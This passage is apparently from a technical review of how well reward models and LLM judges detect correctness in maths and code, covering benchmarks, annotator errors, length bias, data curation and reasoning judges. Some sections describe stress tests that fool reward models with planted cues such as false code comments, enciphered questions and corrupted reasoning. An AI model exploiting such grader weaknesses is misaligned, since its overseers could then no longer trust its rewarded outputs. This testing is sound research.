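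RewardMATH is much harder than PPE because the correct solution must outscore nine wrong ones instead of one, which helps explain why the same Skywork model scores 22% on RewardMATH and 70% on PPE. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the nine wrong solutions are independent draws, the model's 22% corresponds to about 66% accuracy against a single wrong solution. That is in line with its RM-Bench accuracy when styles match. By the same conversion, internlm2-7b-reward's 37% corresponds to about 78%. Like the other tests, RewardMATH thus shows that these models have a real but weak correctness signal in mathematics.

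According to the RewardMATH project page, most language models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero when asked to grade solutions with a number, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same score and ties count as failures.

RewardMATH also contains surface cues. GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, while the wrong ones come from many models, so a scorer's bias for or against GPT-4's style affects the result. Du and colleagues tried using a language model's perplexity as the reward, which favours text that the model can easily predict. This method picked the correct solution in only 2% of problems. They attribute the poor result to irrelevant tokens, but a score this far below the 10% expected by chance means that the correct solutions were systematically less predictable than the wrong ones.

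Something similar may have happened to a reward model that Du and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. It scored 6.8%, so training on correctness labels evidently wasn't enough for it to judge other models' solutions reliably.

A method without any reward training did better. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a solution's reasoning and measured how much probability it gave to the stated final answer. The rest of the solution affects the score only by changing that probability. The method scored 27%, and a 32-billion-parameter version scored 40%, more than any of the scalar reward models. Across eight language models, scores from this method correlated at 0.83 with the models' own ability to solve MATH problems.

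### Removing or changing the question

Whether a solution is correct depends on the question it answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question to test how much reward models use it. They studied models trained to predict the correctness of whole solutions or individual steps, so their results don't apply directly to reward models trained on preferences.

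Xu and colleagues used best-of-N selection on four sets of mathematics problems, which ranged from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. They compared normal selection with two altered versions. In one, the reward model saw only the solutions. In the other, it saw each solution with a question that belonged to a different solution. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the four sets:

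| Source of answers and type of reward model | One answer, no selection | Normal selection | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, step scores from a 1.5B model, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, step scores from a 7B model, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, whole-solution scores, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, step scores, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

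In the first row, removing the question reduced the gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but that gain was only 2.1 points to begin with. The Llama rows are more informative. There, selection with whole-solution scores gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. Across the four rows, selection without the question kept between 71% and 93% of the normal gain.

Giving the reward models a wrong question did more harm than removing the question. With a wrong question, selection among the Llama answers did slightly worse than taking a single answer without selection. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the scores more than deleting the question did. The reward models therefore use the question when it is present, and give lower scores to solutions that don't match it.

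Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and complete, but not whether it follows from the problem. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In best-of-N, all the candidates attempt the same question, and solutions usually restate the numbers they need, so a careful human grader who saw only the solutions could find most arithmetic slips and invalid steps. The grader would miss a solution that misreads the problem and then works through the misreading without error.

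Wu and colleagues found a comparable effect in preference-trained models. They enciphered the question by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet and left the responses readable. Across all of RewardBench, nine of the ten models still chose the better response in 59% to 80% of pairs, while the tenth fell to 19%. Some models may have partly decoded the question, but the responses alone probably contained a good deal of information about which was better.

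Checking internal coherence also has limits. *Reward Under Attack*, a 2026 study of reward models that grade mathematics step by step, found that rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade. These models were more stable than the preference-trained ones were under Wu and colleagues' edits, but they often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning, and they rewarded answers that merely sounded careful.

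The difficulty of the mathematics matters too. The whole-solution model in the third row of the table raised the share of problems solved from 54.0% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 7.7% to 12.4% on OlympiadBench. Part of the reason for the difference is that the small Llama model rarely produces a correct olympiad solution for the reward model to select. Still, the GSM8K result shows that a reward model trained on correctness can be quite useful on elementary problems, even though such models do poorly on RewardMATH.

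### What makes a test hard

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and its v0.2 update appear in all of these tests, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the reward model nearly constant:

| Test | Source of the answers | Chance | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (v0.2 model) | Maths: people (right), GPT-4 (wrong). Code: working and buggy programs | 50 | 95 | 93 |
| reWordBench (v0.2 model) | The same, with notation swapped in maths and false comments in code | 50 | 73 | 22 |
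| JudgeBench | GPT-4o for both | 50 | 77 | 50 |
| PPE | One of four models for both | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4 rewrite (right), pool of 14 models (wrong) | 10 | 22 | none |

Code was harder to judge than mathematics when the wrong answers were a language model's own mistakes. Eight of PPE's nine reward models did better on mathematics, as did all five on JudgeBench. Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggests that this wasn't simply because the coding tasks were harder. They had four language models solve the JudgeBench problems as well as judge the answers. In coding, all four solved more problems than they judged correctly. GPT-4o, for example, solved 74% and judged 60% correctly. In mathematics, all four judged more problems correctly than they solved, with GPT-4o solving 59% and judging 75% correctly. An error in a program may show up only on certain inputs, and a judge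 that can't run the program has to work out which ones. Code isn't uniquely difficult to judge, though, since PPE's nine reward models averaged 56% on its graduate-level science questions, slightly less than on code.

Pairs of answers from a single model were harder than RewardBench's pairs, in which the model that wrote an answer indicates whether it is right. Mixing models makes a test easier only if the differences between them happen to point towards the right answer. RewardMATH uses answers from many models, yet the Skywork model's score there, equivalent to about 66% on two-way comparisons, is no better than its 70% on PPE.

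A reward model can score well below chance only if it relies on a cue that favors wrong answers. Wu and colleagues planted such cues on purpose, but one arose naturally in PPE's code problems, where the longer answer was usually wrong. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer answer, and it scored 31% on code and 50% on mathematics, where length was no guide to correctness. No reward model in PPE scored below 63% on mathematics. On code, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44%, which probably reflects a real tendency to prefer wrong answers.

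On English-language prompts, the same baseline of choosing the longer answer agreed with 61% of human votes from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that learned to prefer length from such votes would be at a disadvantage on PPE's code pairs, where always choosing the shorter answer would score about 69%. The best reward model on code, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, scored 74%, only about 5 points more than that rule.

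## What the training labels teach: annotator studies and retraining experiments

A reward model's correctness signal could be weak because its training labels carry little information about which answers are right. The people who made the labels might not have been able to tell, or might not have checked. Better labels would fix this problem. Alternatively, the labels might be good enough, but the model might be unable to spot a bad derivation or a bug. Fixing that would take a more capable base model.

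Annotator mistakes alone do not establish the first explanation. Suppose annotators pick the right answer in 85% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. A reward model that could recognise correctness would then minimise the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring right answers 1.73 higher than wrong ones. That gap is about four times the 0.41 it would give longer responses if annotators chose them 60% of the time. Random errors shrink the correctness signal without reversing it. Errors do more damage when they follow a visible cue, such as a confident tone, because the model can learn the cue instead. The model learns nothing about correctness from pairs in which both answers are right, however carefully people label them.

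### How often annotators miss errors

A confident tone does seem to hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers then marked several kinds of error, and the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures are the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

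| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in more assertive answers, while the researchers found more. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers, so the increase they found could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups' percentages is harder to dismiss, although the researchers knew which effect they were looking for. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for a typical pair.

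Errors that crowdworkers did notice had little effect on their ratings. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark the errors in 900 answers while a second group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to avoid refusals before falsehoods. However, none of these tasks involved mathematics or code, where an annotator can sometimes run a test instead of relying on tone.

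In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code review by the contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed the results. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per answer, and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, when asked for a critique, ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained for this task, caught more still. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' weaker results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

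These bugs were unusually hard to find. The contractors who inserted them were supposed to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Reviewers wrote more complete critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs. Mentioning a particular bug in a review is also harder than choosing the better of two programs. But a smaller experiment tested that choice, using pairs like those in reward-model benchmarks, in which one solution to a competition problem passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model did not help them significantly.

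Errors also get into real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Most of the answers were not about code.

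Experienced developers did much better on short programs. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave 18 developers 660 pairs of Python solutions, each with one correct program and one that failed its tests. Three developers judged each pair, taking an average of 6.8 minutes each. Their majority vote scored 84.9%, compared with 68.9% for the best language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and about 50% for models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

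The score of 84.9% understates how reliable the developers' choices were, because it gives half credit for undecided pairs. The reported margin of 9.4 points implies that they were undecided on about 19% of the pairs, right on 75% and wrong on 6%. When they chose a program, they were right about 93% of the time. Differences in style may have made the test somewhat easier, since people had written all the correct programs and language models had written all the incorrect ones. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues removed the comments, but other differences in style remained.

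People can label the correctness of short programs well if they spend several minutes on each pair and know that correctness is the criterion. They are much less reliable on subtle bugs in realistic code or on competition problems that they cannot test. There is less evidence about mathematics, though the RewardMATH project estimated that about 20% of PRM800K's human judgements on solution steps are wrong.

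### Length bias in votes and in reward models

Preference data also contain cues unrelated to correctness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured two of them, length and Markdown formatting, in votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen response. To see how closely the votes followed length, they used the phi coefficient, which measures the association between two yes-or-no variables:

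φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

The first variable is whether voters preferred answer A to answer B, and the second is whether A is longer. So n₁₁ is the number of pairs in which A is preferred and longer, n₁₀ is the number in which A is preferred but shorter, and so on. If the order of the answers is random, φ is 0.2 when voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and zero when they ignore length.

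Voters favoured longer answers and, less strongly, more heavily formatted ones. The scores of reward models trained on these votes were more strongly associated with length and formatting than the votes were, so training had exaggerated the bias in the labels. This exaggeration tended to shrink with more training data and larger models.

Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which voters chose the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they chose the shorter one. If voters chose the longer answer in 60% of all pairs, a model with these accuracies would choose it in 66%. With further training, accuracy stayed roughly the same on the first group of pairs and slowly rose on the second. The models apparently learned quickly that voters usually chose the longer answer, and needed far more examples to learn when voters chose the shorter one.

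The labelling method also affects the bias. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their models on three sets of subjective preferences, with and without a statistical adjustment for style. The adjustment made a large difference on votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4, but almost none on HelpSteer2, where several trained annotators labelled each response following written guidelines.

### Better labels with the same kind of model

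The source of the votes makes a considerable difference to a reward model's accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. On RM-Bench, the model trained on Stack Exchange votes averaged 72.5%, while the Reddit and Quora models averaged 60.7% and 60.9%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board reached 75.0%. The websites differ in their content as well as their voters, so these gaps do not measure label quality alone.

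Skywork-Reward-V2 is a much larger attempt to improve the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the scalar design and the Bradley–Terry loss of earlier reward models and started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They curated the pairs in two stages:

- In the first stage, human annotators verified a set of pairs. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model execute code to check programs. They could consult leading language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled further pairs, guided by similar pairs that people had verified.
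- The second stage was automatic. A reward model trained on the human-verified pairs helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and concentrated on the current reward model's weaknesses. For each verified pair the model ranked wrongly, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair it ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose: 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the human choice. The whole process left 26 million pairs for training.

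The results include an earlier Skywork model for comparison. RM-Bench scores are averages over chat, code, mathematics and safety:

| Model | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | not listed | not listed |
| V2, Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 73.2 | 59.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 87.5 | 59.5 |
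| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

The best of these models shows that a scalar reward model can do well. Its Normal accuracy is 21 points higher than the earlier model with the same base, so it did more than lose a preference for long answers. It ranked 33 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs correctly, compared with 21 for the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be between about 64% and 88%, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

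Curating the data helped far more than adding volume. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the initial model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These comparisons use averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show how much of the gain was in mathematics and code.

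An experiment on the human annotation gives the most direct evidence about labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 and added data curated in three different ways:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
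| The full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of the data. Before curation, models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of subset could explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators but not the 3.2-point gain. In a separate check on questions with fairly objective answers, annotators without language-model tools agreed with the verified labels 81% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of the developers who judged short programs, yet curation by unaided annotators barely improved the reward model.

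Some of the original labels favoured the worse response. Liu, Zeng and colleagues took pairs that their process had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them to the training data, which consistently improved the results. Adding such pairs to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's data raised its Hard accuracy by 7 points and its score on JudgeBench's coding pairs from 78.6% to 85.7%. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the swapped labels. Reversing random labels would not make them useful, so many of the discarded pairs must have been labelled the wrong way round.

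It is less clear that human judgement caused the improvement. The annotators had help from some of the strongest language models of the time, which often checked objective answers before a person saw them, so the reward model may have learned correctness partly from those models. But labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points in one comparison. Over eight rounds of curation, filtering by language models and the current reward model raised the average from 71.0 to 74.2, while filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0, or 83.0 with the corrected labels included. People and language models evidently produced better labels together than either did alone.

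Overlap between training data and benchmarks could also have inflated the scores. To check for this, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. Later they searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five, and had a language model examine the matches, which found no real contamination. Copied test questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a search for matching sequences can miss a problem that has been reworded or given different numbers. The data could also contain many pairs that were constructed similarly to the benchmarks' pairs but share no text with them.

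### The same labels with more capable models

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet their accuracy varied widely. The version with 1 billion parameters got 25 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Good labels are evidently not enough for a small model. The two models with about 8 billion parameters differed by 16 points in Hard accuracy, so the base model also matters in some way that its number of parameters does not capture.

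Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of model size more systematically. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, then tested them on questions with known answers in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. More data did not help the smallest model on any of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the MBPP-Plus programming tasks and on instruction following, but got worse on the HumanEvalPack programming tasks and graduate-level science. Only the largest model improved on every test.

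These trends concern the Bradley–Terry loss on the test pairs, not accuracy. A smaller model's loss can rise because its mistakes become more confident, even if it makes no more of them. Still, the labels were the same for all three models, so differences between them must come from the models. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not reduce the loss at any model size. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since their models' scores came to depend less on length while some of the test labels still favored longer responses.

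Tests on inserted bugs also suggest a lack of capability. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a program. The researchers knew which programs contained inserted bugs, so the labels were correct and mistaken preferences could not have misled the classifiers. Small models still struggled, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

Another set of results from Wang, Lin and colleagues makes it possible to compare the effects of data and size. They trained reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange votes. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs after a statistical adjustment for style:

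| Subject and model size | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 7B | 57.7 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Code, 72B | 60.8 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 70.7 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 72.8 | 73.7 | 87.8 |

When trained on the same data, the larger model scored 3 to 8 points higher than the smaller one in code and 2 to 11 points higher in mathematics. Replacing the smallest dataset with the largest, while keeping the same model, added 8 to 11 points in code and 6 to 15 in mathematics, and the larger model gained more in both subjects. The datasets differ in quality and content as well as size, so the comparison can't show which property mattered. But it suggests that weak labels and limited capability can both contribute to low scores, since a capable model can learn much more about correctness than a smaller model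 can from the same data.

Accuracy rose further in most cases when training started from a model already trained on the Stack Exchange votes. The gain was largest where preference data were scarcest. On code, the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. Votes by people who answer and read technical questions appear to contain useful information about correctness, despite their length bias.

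### Labels from answer keys and tests

Developers can also avoid the uncertainty of preference labels by training directly on correctness. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled solutions to grade-school problems, labelled them by their final answers, and trained a verifier to predict which were right. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared final-answer labels with human labels for each step from the PRM800K dataset. On 500 MATH problems, selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% with step labels and 72.4% with final-answer labels, compared with 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

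*AceMath* later trained mathematics reward models on right and wrong solutions, and *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code. *AceCoder* had a language model write test cases for programming questions, ran sampled programs on them, and paired programs that passed many tests with programs that passed few. Using the resulting reward models to pick the best of 32 samples improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by an average of 10 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by 5. Reinforcement learning also improved a base model in only 80 training steps, by more than 25% on HumanEval-Plus, another set of programming tasks, and by 6% on MBPP-Plus. The work used both reward models and direct test results as rewards, so not all of the reinforcement-learning gains are evidence for learned scores.

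Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained separate reward models on many public datasets, including the pairs from *AceCoder*. This allows a comparison with Chatbot Arena votes and with pairs of right and wrong mathematical steps. Each figure is an average over all the subjects in the benchmark:

| Training data | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (55,000) | 55.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
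| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000) | 58.4 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| *AceCoder* pairs (300,000) | 72.5 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| Math-Step-DPO pairs (10,000) | 67.5 | 58.2 | 61.0 |

Pairs based on correctness scored much higher on RM-Bench, where style bias lowers the score. But on PPE's questions with checkable answers, the smaller set of Arena votes did better than either of the other two sets. PPE covers general knowledge, science and instruction following as well as mathematics and code, and training on programs alone may help little with the subjects other than code. Accurate labels in one subject don't necessarily produce a reward model that ranks correct answers higher in others.

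Models can also learn from less certain labels. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write programs and Llama-3-70B-Instruct criticise and revise them, then treated each revision as the better program. They also used the before and after versions of real code changes. Training on both sources raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on their correctness pairs from 48.5% to 62.4%, above the 55.7% scored by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The larger model was poor at judging finished pairs, but its revisions still indicated, on average, which program was better. All the trained models remained far below the developers' 84.9%.

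*Themis* found near-random scores on the qualities developers want from a program besides correctness. One reason may be that an ordinary reward model isn't told which quality to judge. When Liu, Nguyen and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompts of two trained models, security accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other. Human labels would not easily improve these scores, because the same developers who did well on correctness called 74% of the security pairs a tie.

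### Reducing style bias without improving correctness

Debiasing methods such as SteerRM are designed to stop a reward model from favouring length or formatting. In the two-number model, removing that bias alone can raise Hard accuracy only to the level of Normal accuracy, so any further gain requires a stronger correctness signal.

Results for older models are consistent with this limit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list nine earlier reward models with Hard accuracy from 42.1% to 62.8%. Eight of them have Normal accuracy between 71.4% and 76.5%. One of the nine is Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose developers added pairs in which the rejected response is well written but wrong or off-topic. It has the second-highest Hard accuracy, but its Normal accuracy is typical at 73.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2 raised both measures, which suggests that better curation strengthened the correctness signal and reduced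 style bias.

In a more controlled test, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on programs with and without comments, then tested each version both ways. Showing comments during the test lowered accuracy at judging correctness in all four cases, by 3 to 6 points. Comments don't change what a program does, so they could only distract the models or make a faulty program look better. When the test programs had no comments, removing comments from the training data as well raised one model's accuracy from 55.8% to 63.0% but lowered the other's from 63.2% to 59.5%.

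Adjusting for style can leave a reward model with much to learn. After Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 still ranked only 57.7% of RM-Bench's code pairs correctly.

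## Judges that reason before they score

Scalar reward models score a whole solution in a single pass. This, along with their labels, may explain why their correctness signal is weak. If checking a solution takes more steps than one pass allows, better labels alone won't fix the problem, but letting the judge write out its reasoning might.

### Why one pass may be too short

A language model processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the whole text at once but needs the results of the layer below. Llama 3.1 8B, the base of one of the Skywork models, has 32 layers, so a scalar reward model built on it can carry out a chain of roughly 32 dependent steps, however long the solution is. A reasoning judge runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and it can read what it has already written. With 32 layers, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 32,000 steps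 in sequence. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning judges, cites theoretical work on what transformers gain from writing out intermediate steps.

This function searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range:

```python
def find(a, x):
    lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] == x:
            return mid
        if a[mid] < x:
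            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

Suppose a binary search that loops while `lo < hi` has to find 9 in the list [3, 5, 7, 9]. It starts with lo = 0 and hi = 3, looks at position 1, finds 5 and sets lo to 2. It then looks at position 2, finds 7 and sets lo to 3. Now lo equals hi, so the loop stops before checking position 3, and the function reports that 9 is missing. The condition should be `lo <= hi`. A judge can't spot the error from that line alone, because `lo < hi` is correct in another common version of the algorithm. The function also finds 5 and 7 correctly, so the judge has to pick an input that triggers the error and then follow the loop, where each step depends on the one before.

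A scalar model might still recognise this bug from similar programs in its training data, because the bug is common. Mathematics solutions can also be easier to check in one pass, because they usually show their intermediate results. A model can compare line 3 with line 2 and line 7 with line 6 at the same time. A program doesn't show the values its variables will take, so the argument is stronger for code. The argument also doesn't establish whether the problems in reward-model benchmarks are long enough to exceed the limit.

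### Reasoning judges on hard code

JudgeBench has results for models trained to reason at length before answering. These are the percentages of pairs judged correctly in both orders, a rule under which random guessing scores about 25%:

| Judge | Coding (42 pairs) | Maths (56 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no explanation required | 61.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 66.1 |
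| o1-preview | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| o3-mini, low | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini, medium | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| o3-mini, high | 100.0 | 87.5 |

Every judge below the first row had the same prompt, with instructions to write its own answer and then analyse both responses, so GPT-4o also wrote out some reasoning. This helped in mathematics, where it got 42 pairs right instead of 37, but not in coding, where it got 25 instead of 26. A short written analysis was evidently not enough to find the bugs.

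The reasoning models differ from GPT-4o in more than the length of their reasoning, so the three o3-mini rows, which come from one model at different reasoning levels, make a better comparison. o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at the high setting and 35 at the low setting. If the settings were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same setting less than 2% of the time. In mathematics, the high setting got only two more pairs right than the low setting.

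*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 5,352 pairs based on programming-contest problems. Judges had to pick the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program, or the correct unit test. Models stronger than GPT-4o wrote the answers, so the mistakes were often subtle. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of each pair, so chance is 50%. Judges without long reasoning averaged between 53% and 59% over the three tasks, and reasoning models averaged between 63% and 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

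Some of this gap reflects newer and more capable models. But of two judges built from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 67.7%, while the one with extensive extra training on code averaged 57.2%. Two of *AceCoder*'s scalar reward models averaged 52.9% and 55.3%, so training on correctness helped them little on problems this hard.

The advantage of reasoning shrinks when a judge has to score one program at a time, as many training methods require. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten reasoning models to score each program from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B ranked 46% of the pairs correctly and 7% incorrectly, and tied the other 47%. When it compared the two programs directly, it was right 77% of the time. Surface features can also mislead reasoning judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy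 by up to 14 points.

### The same model with and without reasoning

A direct test of the single-pass explanation would change only whether the judge writes out its reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, came close to this. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs in two modes. In the fast mode, the model reads both answers and names the better one in its first token. In the slow mode, it reasons in writing first. The table also includes the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same base:

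| Model built on Qwen3-8B | Training pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 20,000 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Slow mode | 20,000 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 26 million | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Reasoning added 8 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. The slow mode, which reasons before it scores, also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage left the fast mode's accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain probably comes from the reasoning. A judgement took 27 seconds in the slow mode and 0.12 seconds in the fast mode. The scores cover all subjects, so they don't show how much of the gain was in mathematics and code.

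In 700 JudgeBench comparisons, the slow mode, which reasons before scoring, was right in 180 where the fast mode was wrong, and wrong in 127 where the fast mode was right. Although Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes overthinks, chance may explain many of those 127 cases. The fast mode was right in 64.5% of comparisons and the slow mode was wrong in 27.9%. If those two outcomes were independent, they would occur together in 18.0% of comparisons, and they did so in 18.1%. On these difficult pairs, a correct fast verdict gave almost no indication of whether the slow mode would also be right. On RM-Bench, the two modes agreed much more often than chance would predict.

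Chen and colleagues trained larger reasoning judges, called RM-R1. The judge first decides whether a question is about chat or needs reasoning. For a chat question it writes grading criteria, and for a mathematics or coding question it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. Some of the judges started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and first imitated about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models. Others started from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and received a simpler prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both kinds for verdicts that matched the labels. Their average accuracies on RM-Bench were:

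| Starting model | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7B | 67.0 | 54.6 | 66.6 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 83.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary, 14B | 75.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 90.5 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary, 32B | 80.2 | 66.8 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning, 32B | 91.8 | 74.1 | 74.2 |

The best judge scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, far above Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 60.6% and 54.5%. Starting from a reasoning model raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points in mathematics and 2 to 9 in code, and slightly lowered it in chat. This may be because long reasoning helps mainly with problems that need working out, but earlier training on mathematics and code could also explain it.

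Only part of RM-R1's lead over older reward models comes from reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only a verdict, it averaged 75.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for the version that reasoned.

### Training verifiers for code

The experiments in *Aletheia* varied the length of the reasoning more systematically. Each question came with two to five programs written by the same language model, exactly one of which passed all its tests. The verifier had to pick that program without running any of them, and picking at random would succeed 32% of the time. All the verifiers in this table learned by reinforcement learning, with different limits on the length of their reasoning. The figures are the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four test sets:

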